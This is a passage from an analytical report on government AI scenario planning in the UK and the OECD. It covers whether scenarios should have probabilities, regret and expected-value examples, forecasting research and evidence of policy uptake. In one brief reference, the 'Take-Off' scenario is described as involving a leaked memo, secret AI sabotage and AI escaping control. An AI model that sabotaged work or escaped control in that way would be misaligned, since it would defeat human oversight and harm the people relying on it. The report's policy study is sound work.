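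Scenarios are not meant to be accurate, as foresight staff point out, so Take-Off shouldn't be marked down because it hasn't happened. But the office does require its scenarios to be plausible, and events have already ruled out Progress Stalls. AI in that scenario's 2030 is weaker than AI in 2026, which would take a drastic ban or a disaster. A cybersecurity agency that tested its defences against the scenario's four-hour figure would be preparing for weaker attackers than it already faces.

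## Should official scenarios come with probabilities?

The OECD's February 2026 paper gave none of its four scenarios a probability, because Hobbs and colleagues thought the future of AI too uncertain. Officials who read it could not tell that Progress Stalls deserved less attention than the other three. Four months later, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) also put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its report. But a ministry with a limited budget can't prepare equally for every future, so somebody has to decide which ones matter most.

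### The argument from deep uncertainty

GO-Science treats AI as a case of deep uncertainty. On that view, a 30% probability for "Transformation Economy" would only be someone's opinion. Officials might mistake it for a measurement and plan only for the scenario rated most likely.

GO-Science would rather policymakers look for policies that work in every scenario. In its first set of AI scenarios, the UK government called this a "resilient course of action". The reasoning is sound where such a policy exists, because an option that beats its rivals in every scenario also beats them on average, however the scenarios are weighted.

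A scenario's probability would also be hard to define. The British scenarios are not mutually exclusive, since the future could mix them or move from one to another. The OECD's four do not cover every possibility and could happen in sequence, for example if AI advanced rapidly until 2027 and then reached a plateau. Each British narrative also combines several events. "Slow Burn" includes a slowdown in AI progress, a market correction and populist campaigns against AI. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, all three would happen only one time in eight. Under the policy-off rule, a probability for "Transformation Economy" would be the chance of that future if the British government took no new action, and nobody could check the figure once the government had acted.

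These problems mostly disappear if the probabilities cover AI capability alone. British policy has little effect on how capable AI becomes, and GO-Science could draw the boundaries between its three capability trajectories so that exactly one of them comes true.

GO-Science already weights its scenarios somewhat, though without numbers. In its key findings, it expects the frontier AI market to remain highly concentrated, which counts against "Open Frontier", where many companies and countries compete. It also expects rapid and extensive adoption in most futures, which counts against "Slow Burn". An official who read only the narratives would miss both expectations. Hobbs and colleagues asked their specialists eight questions, including what peak performance they expected by 2030, but did not ask for probabilities. They could therefore report which scenarios most expectations matched, but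 not how likely the specialists thought each scenario was.

### A retraining scheme in two futures

Many expensive policies do well in some scenarios and badly in others. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a labour ministry must choose between a full national retraining scheme and a small one that it can expand later. It scores the benefit of each in two of the British scenarios, one with few job losses and one with many:

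| Scheme | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Small, expandable | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Regret is the gap between what a scheme achieves in a scenario and what the best available scheme would have achieved there. The full scheme has a regret of 4 points in "Slow Burn", and the small one has a regret of 3 points in "Transformation Economy". A ministry that wants to minimise its largest regret can therefore choose the small scheme without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

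A ministry that maximises expected value does need them. If *p* is the probability of "Transformation Economy", and "Slow Burn" is the only alternative, the expected values are

Full: 2(1 − *p*) + 8*p* = 2 + 6*p*

Small: 6(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 6 − *p*

The full scheme is better when 2 + 6*p* is greater than 6 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 4/7 (about 57%).

The ministry can use this result without a precise forecast. An adviser who puts *p* at 20% and another who puts it at 45% disagree substantially about AI, but both should recommend the small scheme. If the evidence raised *p* to 90%, the full scheme would be worth 7.4 and the small one 5.1. A ministry that still chose by regret would pick the small scheme and give up 2.3 points, because its rule doesn't use evidence about which future is coming.

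The regret rule can also give odd results when the list of options changes. Suppose someone proposes a wage guarantee worth 0 in "Slow Burn" and 12 in "Transformation Economy". The largest regrets become 4 for the full scheme, 7 for the small one and 6 for the guarantee. The ministry would now switch from the small scheme to the full one, although it has learned nothing new about either and does not want the guarantee. Regret remains a reasonable guide when nobody has any idea what *p* is, but officials still have to make judgements when they use it.

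### What readers do with unweighted futures

If an official report gives no probabilities for its scenarios, each side in a budget dispute can cite the one that suits it. A finance ministry can use "Slow Burn" to argue for spending less on retraining, while a labour ministry can use "Transformation Economy" from the same report to argue for spending more.

Decision-makers may also fail to act at all. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) cite RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, which range from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". They argue that such a wide range gives officials too little guidance, since officials need to know which future is most likely. Henry Kissinger had a similar complaint in 1973, when he was running American foreign policy. He wanted "estimates of the relevant betting odds" (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, *Geopolitical Forecasting*, 2021).

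Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, also found that scenarios can distort judgement. He had political experts imagine many ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

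The effect was strongest among specialists whom Tetlock calls "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters. More detail made it worse, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book. Finding a story more likely because it is more detailed is a logical mistake, since each added detail makes the story less probable. "Take-Off", with its leaked memo and secret sabotage, may therefore strike readers as more likely than a bare statement that AI might escape control, although that statement covers "Take-Off" and many other futures.

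LeCompte describes the evidence that scenario exercises reduce accuracy as limited, and neither topic involved AI. Given the findings, a foresight unit would probably get inflated figures if it asked the people who had just written its scenarios to assign them probabilities. It would do better to ask forecasters who had not taken part, and to have them divide 100% among outcomes that cannot overlap.

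### Keeping score

Unweighted scenarios are also very hard to check for accuracy afterwards. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson et al., 2012) explains that researchers can normally measure a forecast's accuracy only if it clearly defines the event and gives a number. Readers may take "might happen" to mean anything from 10% to 90%, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), and forecasters who turn out wrong often reply that the event nearly happened or will still happen later. The OECD could likewise say of its Progress Stalls scenario that the stall has yet to begin.

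A common measure for numerical forecasts is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two foresight units had forecast in February 2026 whether METR would report a time horizon above 24 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 27 hours in November, so a unit that had said 80% would score 0.04 and one that had said 30% would score 0.49. One question proves little, but after 50 of them a government would know which unit to listen to.

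In their 2012 critique of the *Global Trends* series, Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock asked the US National Intelligence Council to give "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities". The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes the critique at length. The reports made some checkable claims, such as the 1997 prediction that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. Other claims were very general, such as the prediction that the world would have several centres of power by 2025.

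Horowitz and Tetlock doubted that anyone could forecast much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead. They still recommended experiments, and wrote that they would do so even if they were 80% or 90% sure that the reports could not be improved. They reasoned that an experiment that costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of success pays for itself if success is worth more than $50 million, and that governments regularly make decisions worth billions.

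Probabilities would not have fixed every failure. The edition of *Global Trends* published some months before the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not mention al-Qaeda or a terrorist attack on American soil. Horowitz told The Washington Times (2012) that its writers had recognised the growing threat from such groups but lacked imagination. Scenarios are meant to supply that imagination, and forecasters can't give odds on an event nobody has thought of. Reviewers can also learn from a report without scoring it. Wirtz and George's *Assessing Futures Intelligence* identified several biases in the analysis of the 2025 edition.

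### False precision and other dangers

An old objection is that numbers suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) quote him in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and test the objection on 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. They found that rounding the numbers into the broad ranges expressed by words such as "likely" made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information.

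That result applies less well to AI in 2030, because tournament questions usually resolve within about a year. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the best forecasters in the tournament were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary ones were 80 days ahead. At five years, he said, hardly anyone beats random guessing by much, and those who do are no better than simple extrapolation.

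Some long-range forecasts have done better. For *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. AI capability changes fast, so the study only weakly supports attaching probabilities to AI scenarios. AI forecasts also go out of date quickly, as the rapid revisions of November 2026 showed, but a percentage in a printed report would stay there for years.

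A minister who sees a probability of 20% may also stay anchored to it long after the evidence has changed. Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply to Horowitz and Tetlock, warned that more investment in accuracy could give leaders unfounded confidence in the accuracy of long-range forecasts, and so lead to unnecessary or harmful policies. It also expressed doubt that small gains in accuracy would help policymakers, who have their own biases, and noted that policies based on a forecast may change the future it describes.

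Readers can misinterpret even a good probability estimate. When President Obama asked how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, his advisers' estimates ranged from 35% to 95%, with a median of 75%. Obama called it "50-50", according to Edge (2015). In the retraining example, treating 75% as 50% would reverse the decision, because the full scheme is better at 75% and the small one at 50%.

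Politicians could also misuse a number. If GO-Science gave "Take-Off" a 10% chance, an opposition party could wrongly say that the government expected rogue AI, and a minister who disliked regulation could wrongly say that the country was 90% safe. But politicians can already misuse scenarios without probabilities by quoting whichever one they like, and a published figure would at least help critics correct them.

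### Middle courses

Likelihood words are the least controversial compromise, if the unit defines them. The National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018) shows the seven standard terms that American intelligence analysts use, each tied to a range of probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and a "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%. The threshold in the retraining example is 57%, so those two terms would almost settle the choice. GO-Science has used such words for single claims. The UK government's 2023 paper on future risks reported that many experts considered an existential threat from frontier AI "highly unlikely".

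Early-warning indicators give officials more to act on. Scoblic and Tetlock propose breaking each scenario into a cluster of short-term questions, precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer them without asking what they mean. For "Transformation Economy", one question might be whether the best open-weight model will trail the best private one by more than 12 months on Epoch AI's capability index at the end of 2027. Another might be whether the largest British accountancy firms will hire at least a fifth fewer trainees in 2027 than in 2026. If the forecasts for most of these questions rose together, the labour ministry could start expanding its small scheme before the job losses came.

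RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have turned this idea into a procedure, which Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A team defines the issue, writes scenarios, and breaks them down into drivers, signals and forecasting questions. It maps the questions by importance, feeds the forecasts back into the scenarios, briefs policymakers, and then starts again. The team prioritises questions whose answers could change a decision, which for the labour ministry means those whose answers could move *p* across 57%.

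The third compromise is to publish expert forecasts beside the scenarios without assigning probabilities to the scenarios themselves. Forecasters can then update their figures every few months without anyone having to rewrite the scenarios. This seems the best fit for AI, as long as the forecasts concern capability markers and each have a date. Intelligence agencies may still resist. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* to find out why US agencies had not systematically adopted prediction markets and polls, which are often more accurate than traditional analysis.

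Official bodies have taken a few steps toward assigning probabilities to AI scenarios. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day scenario exercise with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to deal with the most challenging scenarios at once, partly because of their "increasing plausibility". That phrase could describe a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 50%. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* has a chapter on the probabilities of its three projections for AI progress, but the institute is not a government body. It is unclear whether any government has published numerical probabilities for its own AI scenarios.

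The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments requested, comes closest to the third compromise. Its chapter on future capabilities contains both the OECD's scenarios and the pilot forecasts of a sharp acceleration, but those forecasts are not probabilities for the scenarios. The OECD could connect the two by asking the same forecasters how likely AI is to reach each scenario's task length by mid-2030.

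## Have the UK scenarios changed policy?

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its AI scenarios. It has described only one case in detail, an exercise by the health department, and has not published what the department concluded or did next.

Uptake means documented use of foresight work in a government decision. Evidence for it comes in four grades. Imagine that the education department plans to buy AI tutors for schools:

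- **Circulation:** The officials in charge receive the scenarios.
- **Exercise:** They work through the scenarios with the plan in front of them.
- **Citation:** The published plan refers to the scenarios.
- **Changed decision:** Records show that ministers chose a three-year contract over a ten-year one because the longer contract failed in two scenarios.

The grades describe how much outsiders can verify. Citations don't reliably show influence, because officials may not cite an exercise that changed their decision, or may cite one in a plan they had already settled.

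### Claims of wide use

An outline of the first set of scenarios was publicly circulated about a week before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The UK government stated that the discussion paper containing the outline did not represent government policy, and wrote that the scenarios should help policymakers develop proposals "resilient to uncertainty". A week is too short to rewrite a summit agenda, though the organisers may have seen drafts earlier. It is unclear whether any delegation changed its position because of the scenarios.

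The claim about departments is stronger. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that departments had used the first set "widely", including to stress-test policies, and that it was in "regular demand". If that is right, the scenarios reached the second grade, exercise. The office is well placed to know, because its foresight team helps departments apply the scenarios. But it also had a reason to describe the first set as useful, because it was launching a second. It did not name any department that had used the first set or any policy that had been tested.

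There is more evidence that the second set of scenarios has circulated. Global Government Forum passed the Government Office for Science's instructions on to public servants in July 2026. Londonderry's chamber of commerce recommended the office's scenarios to local firms as a framework for planning staff, investment and skills.

The office wants the new scenarios to become a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. Other teams have written their own. *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a Government Analysis Function post by the head of a Cabinet Office foresight team, gives three scenarios for government analysts' work over the next five years. The post refers to news stories from around spring 2025, so the author may have written it before GO-Science published its full report that April.

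### How the three exercises work

GO-Science recommended backcasting, stress-testing and a test against shocks in its first report and gave fuller instructions for all three in its second.

In a backcasting exercise, suppose officials want young people to still be able to start careers in law, accountancy and software in 2030. They work backwards from that future to the steps needed to reach it. For firms to be training people for AI-assisted work in 2030, professional bodies might have to change their exams by 2028, and the government might have to pay for trials in 2027. Finally, the officials separate what the government controls, such as the money for trials, from what it can only influence, such as the exams, and look for steps that would help in several futures. The result is a shared vision for 2030 and a plan for reaching it.

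Stress-testing begins with a policy. For each of the five scenarios, the team asks:

1. Which features of this future would help or hinder the policy?
2. How would its success differ from one future to another?
3. Who would gain and who would lose?
4. What should the government start, stop or adapt today?
5. Which actions deserve priority, for example because they help in more than one future?

The team should finish with a sturdier policy, a list of the assumptions behind it, and the points at which it would need to change.

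The third exercise tests plans against three types of shock, and the office gives an example of each. A policy may fail, as when AI systems pass the agreed safety checks but nobody can evaluate them for every use. A trend may stop, for instance if the big technology companies no longer catch up with a rival that has gained an edge. Or something unexpected may happen, such as every country supporting the same safety standards. Officials ask whether the shock would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their sector, and what preparations would make them more resilient. Even a welcome shock, like the last example, would force a department to rewrite plans that assumed countries would disagree.

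### One policy in five futures

In this hypothetical example, the government plans to pay employers £10,000 a year towards each trainee they hire in law, accountancy or software, where a trainee costs £30,000. The descriptions of junior jobs below come from the office's scenarios, but the results for the subsidy are illustrative.

| Scenario | Junior jobs in 2030 | How the subsidy does |
|---|---|---|
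| Slow Burn | Some firms hire fewer juniors, and most jobs survive | Mostly pays for trainees whom firms would have hired anyway |
| Open Frontier | Firms in exposed sectors lay off many junior staff | Saves posts, because AI still needs people for open-ended work |
| Augmented Growth | Firms expand and unemployment stays stable | Mostly unnecessary, though trainees could learn to cope when AI fails |
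| Transformation Economy | Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors | Too small to compete with the price of AI |
| Take-Off | Most people can no longer contribute much through office work | Trains people for careers that may disappear |

Suppose that in "Slow Burn" firms would have hired 100,000 trainees without the scheme and hire 105,000 with it. The government pays £1.05 billion for all 105,000, which is £210,000 for each of the 5,000 extra posts. The obvious fix is to pay only for trainees above the number a firm hired last year. If last year's total was also 100,000, the same 5,000 posts would cost £50 million.

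That fix fails in "Open Frontier". A firm that had ten trainees last year might cut them to five, or keep eight with government help. Under the new rule it gets nothing in either case, so it cuts to five. The team could instead compare each firm with the average for its sector. If the sector cuts trainees by half and this firm keeps eight out of ten, the government pays for the three posts above the average. In "Slow Burn", where most firms keep their trainees, a firm would still have to beat its sector's average to qualify.

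Even with the better rule, the scheme fails in "Transformation Economy". If AI does a trainee's work for £15,000 a year, a subsidised trainee at £20,000 still costs more. To make trainees cheaper than AI, the government would have to pay over £15,000 for each one just as its tax revenue was falling. In "Take-Off", the government would do better to spend the money on jobs that need physical presence or human contact. The team would therefore add a review to the scheme that begins once AI costs less than a subsidised trainee.

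The choice of scenarios can determine whether a team accepts or rejects a policy. A team that tested the subsidy only in the three scenarios with the most capable AI would leave out "Open Frontier", where the subsidy works best. It would find the subsidy unnecessary in one scenario, too small in another and misdirected in the third, and would probably reject it.

### The health department's exercise

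The Department of Health and Social Care used just those three futures in its own exercise, which it called a deep dive. It adapted them from the Government Office for Science's scenarios instead of writing new ones. The department wanted to find out where its current strategies might fail and identify actions that would work in several futures. The office described the method in a case study in the 2026 report.

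In the first phase, the department kept the structure of critical uncertainties but "treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption rather than a variable". It reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case, and that the open question was how the British health system would deploy it, govern it and capture its value. It then gave four of the other uncertainties a meaning for health and care:

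- **Access:** whether the system has the infrastructure and skills to use AI at scale, and whom it would then depend on.
- **Security:** whether rules can manage the risks without making Britain less competitive.
- **Adoption:** how deeply the system integrates AI, and whether this builds British capability or ties hospitals to one supplier's platform.
- **Global cooperation:** whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and how much influence it has over international standards.

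In the second phase, the department chose "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" and extended each further into the future, to put the system under more extreme but still plausible conditions. It examined all three through the same eight lenses, or headings for analysis, which let it compare the results. The lenses were arranged in two layers. The three in the first layer covered strategy, namely capability and readiness, value and sovereignty, and competitive position. The five in the second covered effects on the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity.

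In the third phase, the department interviewed people in the AI sector, clinicians, regulators, academics, its own teams and other parts of government. It asked them whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats each might bring. Researchers anonymised the transcripts, labelled passages by theme and used the results to refine the scenarios, while keeping the office's underlying logic.

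The published account is solid evidence that a department ran an exercise and could adapt general scenarios to its own field. But it covers only the method. It leaves out the strategies the department tested, the failures it found, the actions it took and the number of interviews.

The case also doesn't support the office's claim that departments had already used the first set of scenarios "widely". "Augmented Growth" is new in the 2026 edition, so the department must have worked with the new scenarios, probably in draft.

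### Was it sensible to assume capable AI?

The office built its scenarios around different levels of AI capability, but the best-documented user, a health department, left out the low end of that range. There are good reasons to do this, since a health department has almost no influence over how capable AI becomes but a lot over what hospitals buy, and AI outperforms experts in several fields by 2030 even in the office's slowest trajectory. Capability also varied more than the word "baseline" suggests. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" score 3 for capability and "Take-Off" scores 5, so the department considered both AI that matches most people and AI that outperforms experts.

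But selecting scenarios by capability also narrowed the range of adoption. The three that the department chose score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption across the economy. It left out "Slow Burn", which has the lowest score, 1, even though it had listed adoption among its open questions. In that scenario, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare. The department may have reintroduced some of that variation when it rewrote the scenarios for health.

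Leaving out the "Open Frontier" scenario weakened the analysis of suppliers. In that scenario, a hospital could run cheap open-weight models on its own computers and so depend less on one American company. None of the three chosen scenarios has such strong competition between suppliers.

The single assumption of "high capability" is also a poor fit for the AI of late 2026, because these systems are excellent at checkable tasks and much weaker at open-ended ones. Hospitals have both kinds of work. A biopsy can confirm whether software read a scan correctly, but no test can show whether a frail patient who lives alone was ready to go home.

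The omission could be harmful when decisions take years to reverse. Suppose the department trains 300 radiologists a year and cuts this to 200 for five years because AI reads scans well in all the scenarios it considered. If hospitals then adopt AI as slowly as in "Slow Burn", the health service will be 500 radiologists short and will need years to train more. If the department keeps all 300 places and AI takes over, it will have 500 too many, which is wasteful, but some could check the software or retrain in another specialty.

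The assumption was therefore reasonable for questions about who supplies AI and who profits from it, but poor for deciding how many people to train. Adding "Slow Burn" would have raised the number of assessments from 24 to 32 and given the department one scenario in which patients and courts limited the use of AI.

### The search for citations

The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 long-term risks from crop pests to AI, comes closest to citing the AI scenarios. The Cabinet Office and GO-Science wrote it and published it on 8 July 2025, ten weeks after the first AI scenarios came out in full. For the parts about the future, they used "pre-existing government scenarios", which they did not name, and held new workshops on subjects that had none. The AI scenarios were an obvious candidate, since GO-Science was working on both documents.

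The chapter on AI cites the 2023 paper on future risks, which outlines the five scenarios, but for the fact that AI can generate content and pass exams, not for anything about 2030. The chapter lists job losses and an arms race between countries as longer-term uncertainties. Both feature in the scenarios, but they are also among the most familiar worries about AI. The list does not include how capable AI will become, so here too the capability range seems to have been left out. Even if the team did use the scenarios, that would mostly show GO-Science drawing on its own work.

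The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the main AI strategy of the period, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), in January 2025. This was three months before the scenarios appeared, so the plan could not cite the full report. It could have drawn on an internal copy or the 2023 outline, but it is unclear whether it did. It is also unclear whether officials relied on the scenarios in the 2025 National Security Strategy, in evidence to select committees or in impact assessments.

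Labour policy is a better test, because job losses were central to one of the first five scenarios. The government has set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to study how AI changes employment. The UK Government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reviewed the evidence in connection with the unit's launch. It cites METR, the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and many academic studies, but none of its 21 footnotes refers to the scenarios.

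This counts only slightly against the scenarios, because the paper reviews existing evidence, and a scenario set in 2030 is not evidence about jobs today. The officials also planned to monitor six groups of indicators, including the length of tasks that AI can complete, the share of firms using it and the number of job adverts in exposed occupations. GO-Science recommends this kind of monitoring, but the paper doesn't link the indicators to any scenarios. If AI could do month-long tasks, for example, the unit would still need to know which other figures distinguish "Augmented Growth", where most people keep their jobs, from "Transformation Economy", where many lose them.

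The unit's work so far has mainly been measurement. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot, run alongside the unit, to measure how much AI speeds up common workplace tasks. The pilot aimed for a representative sample of British workers. The unit is mostly a potential source of evidence for the scenarios, rather than a user of them. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science referred questions about automation, productivity and growth to the unit and to a planned AI Economics Institute, which were preparing more detailed analysis. Their results could improve the next set of scenarios, but the referral does not show that either body had used the current set.

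### What ministers told Parliament

Ministers gave Parliament nearly the same answer several times. Asked in July 2025 how many jobs might be lost to AI, Clark (2025), replying for DSIT, gave no number but said the government was "planning for a range of plausible outcomes" (*Artificial Intelligence*). Johnson (2025) used almost the same words for the Department for Work and Pensions on 10 September (*Employment*), and Narayan (2026) repeated them for DSIT in January (*Artificial Intelligence*).

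The phrase sounds like scenario planning, as does the accompanying promise to monitor data that would show which outcome was approaching. It could refer to the GO-Science scenarios or to any others that officials had written. In another answer, on 19 September, Johnson said that the Department for Work and Pensions had made no current assessment of AI's potential impact on employment. Planning for several outcomes without such an assessment would be weak stress-testing, unless another department had made one.

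In a House of Lords debate in early 2026, a member worried that the government did not seem to have tested a scenario in which AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them, according to Westminster Brief's *AI labour market changes*. GO-Science had published such a scenario, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", the previous April. The minister who replied did not mention it, and instead cited the Future of Work Unit and a plan to teach 10 million workers AI skills. This is weak evidence that departments have not used the scenario, because ministers have little time to answer in the Lords. But if a department had tested its employment policies against it, saying so would have been the natural reply.

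Some of the work may be secret. In late 2025 a Whitehall source told Vickers that the government had commissioned several pieces of research on AI and jobs, "none of it for external consumption" (*Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*). As a published example of such modelling, Vickers cited the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, which had estimated that AI would displace almost 1.5 million workers in its most likely scenario and 3 million in its worst. GO-Science's scenarios contain no comparable job figures, which makes them harder to use in a budget or a newspaper article.

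### Missing evidence and missing effects

No changed decision has come to light so far. How much this says about the scenarios depends on how often officials would cite them if they had mattered. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the scenarios did or did not influence a certain policy paper, and that officials cite such influences 30% of the time. If the paper has no citation, the chance that the scenarios influenced it falls only from 50% to

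(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

If officials cite their influences 90% of the time, the probability that a scenario influenced a policy that doesn't cite it falls to about 9%. The best evidence therefore comes from documents in which officials have to explain their reasoning, such as impact assessments. Speeches and short written answers reveal much less.

Officials could not refer the public to the full first report until April 2025, so a lack of citations before then is weak evidence that they did not use it. The second set of scenarios came out in June 2026, and a department that began a policy review that month may not have finished it by December. The most informative period is the 14 months in between, when the first set was public and, according to the office, in regular demand.

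Three kinds of record would show more about whether the scenarios changed policy than further searches for citations would. The first is a record of a decision before and after a scenario exercise. The health department could publish one strategy it tested, the weakness it found and what it changed, if anything. A finding that the strategy already worked in all three scenarios would also be useful, because it would give ministers a reason to keep the strategy.

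The second is an evaluation. Officials could write down their preferred option before and after a workshop, and a reviewer could check a year later which option the department adopted. Half of the teams could discuss the same policy without the scenarios, to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of spending a day thinking about AI.

The third is the cost. The Government Office for Science names nine people who led or worked on the second set, and 13 departments and agencies sent staff to its workshops, but it doesn't say how much money or time they spent. A rough figure would be enough to judge whether the work was worthwhile. If a set cost £1 million and one exercise saved 1% of a £500 million programme, the saving would be £5 million, five times the cost.

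## What helps or stops foresight work reaching decisions?

Other countries besides Britain also have scenarios with no known effect on a decision. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of studies that evaluated scenarios, gives several reasons why even well-made scenarios fail to affect policy. They may contain irrelevant information, the people who matter may not support them, or the organisation may have no settled way of using them. The agency also noted a shortage of research.

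### Whether scenarios change minds

A scenario exercise can affect a decision only if it changes what somebody thinks. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found three earlier experiments on whether scenarios do this, all with students. In one, business students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios, while in another, psychology undergraduates became more sure. In the third, scenarios made students less likely to be swayed by the wording of a choice.

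Phadnis and colleagues tested working professionals instead, at three American transport bodies that had to choose investments for the next 30 years. The experts included company heads, freight managers and government planners. Each first said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were. They then read and discussed one scenario in a group, with scenarios assigned at random within each type of employer. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed up to three as wasteful. They then answered the original questions again. Finally, the groups compared their results, and the experts answered the questions once more at the end of the day.

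After using scenarios, people at a state transport department changed the advice or their confidence in it for 55% of 343 judgements. At a port, people changed 70% of 285. Average confidence at the port barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certain, so the scenarios did not make people there generally more or less cautious.

Changes in experts' judgements did depend on how an investment fared in the scenario they had been given. At the port, when a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% for all investments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall.

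The third study took place at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure:

| Strategy | Before the workshop | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible): commit to specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible): set money aside for that type of infrastructure | 7% | 11% |

These are the best figures available on officials and scenarios, but they probably overstate the effect. The agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited, so the researchers had no control group. Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, even without a scenario. At the port, each expert's own vote helped determine whether an investment counted as useful, so some of the agreement was built in. The researchers' statistical test treated the 351 judgements at the federal agency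 as independent, although they came from only 27 people. Nobody measured whether the changes lasted beyond the day.

Two of the results still matter for AI scenarios. First, people moved towards whatever suited the scenario they had spent the morning on, so whoever picks the scenarios can steer the advice. A team that studies only futures with highly capable AI will probably come to prefer policies that suit those futures. Second, experts were much less likely to change judgements they were already certain about. At the port, one scenario changed 37% of those judgements, compared with 71% of all judgements. A minister who has announced a policy is likely to be similarly hard to persuade.

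Scenarios can still weaken people's commitment to an old strategy in some conditions. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a laboratory game in which players had to abandon their strategy to succeed. Scenario analysis helped them do so by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had done before.

### Comparisons between countries

The broadest comparison is *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), by the School of International Futures, a foresight consultancy and training body. GO-Science commissioned it to learn how Britain could improve. It covers Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and draws on published work, interviews with practitioners and a workshop with more than 30 of them.

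It found no single arrangement that works everywhere. Successful systems tended to combine a central unit with teams in departments, a few regular publications, trained staff and visible champions. They also involved policymakers in the work instead of just sending them reports. Interviewees named obstacles including political pressure to think short-term, departments that work separately, and officials who trust numbers more than stories.

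The study is useful for learning what practitioners believe, but it is a poor test of whether they are right. The school chose the eight countries from a longer list partly because it already thought their foresight influenced policy. The study would therefore have missed a government that had a central unit and a champion but whose foresight had little influence. The school cited Singapore, which recovered from the global financial crisis faster than other nations, as an example of foresight's value, but the recovery could have many other causes. The school conceded that it is hard to show that foresight directly caused a policy change.

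*Strategic Foresight in Public Policy* (Habegger, 2010) compares Britain, Singapore and the Netherlands. It distinguishes foresight's role in informing officials about trends from its role in helping them learn together and form a common view of what they want. To inspire other governments, the OECD (2021) collected national examples of foresight built into government institutions, but it did not test what works. Elsewhere, the OECD argues that governments must turn knowledge about possible futures into concrete innovation. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, ranks Finland and Singapore among the world's best at foresight but finds that both struggle to turn it into strategic impact.

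### The inquiry at Westminster

In June 2023 the House of Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other select committees, began an inquiry into strategic thinking across government. The inquiry covered more than scenarios, and it relied on testimony from former ministers, officials, academics and campaigners rather than measurement.

Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, said governments waste the start of a parliament, when they could turn a manifesto into a plan. The Treasury then fills the gap with spending reviews, according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). Matthew Flinders, a politics professor, blamed frequent changes of minister, departments working in isolation and advice prepared in secret.

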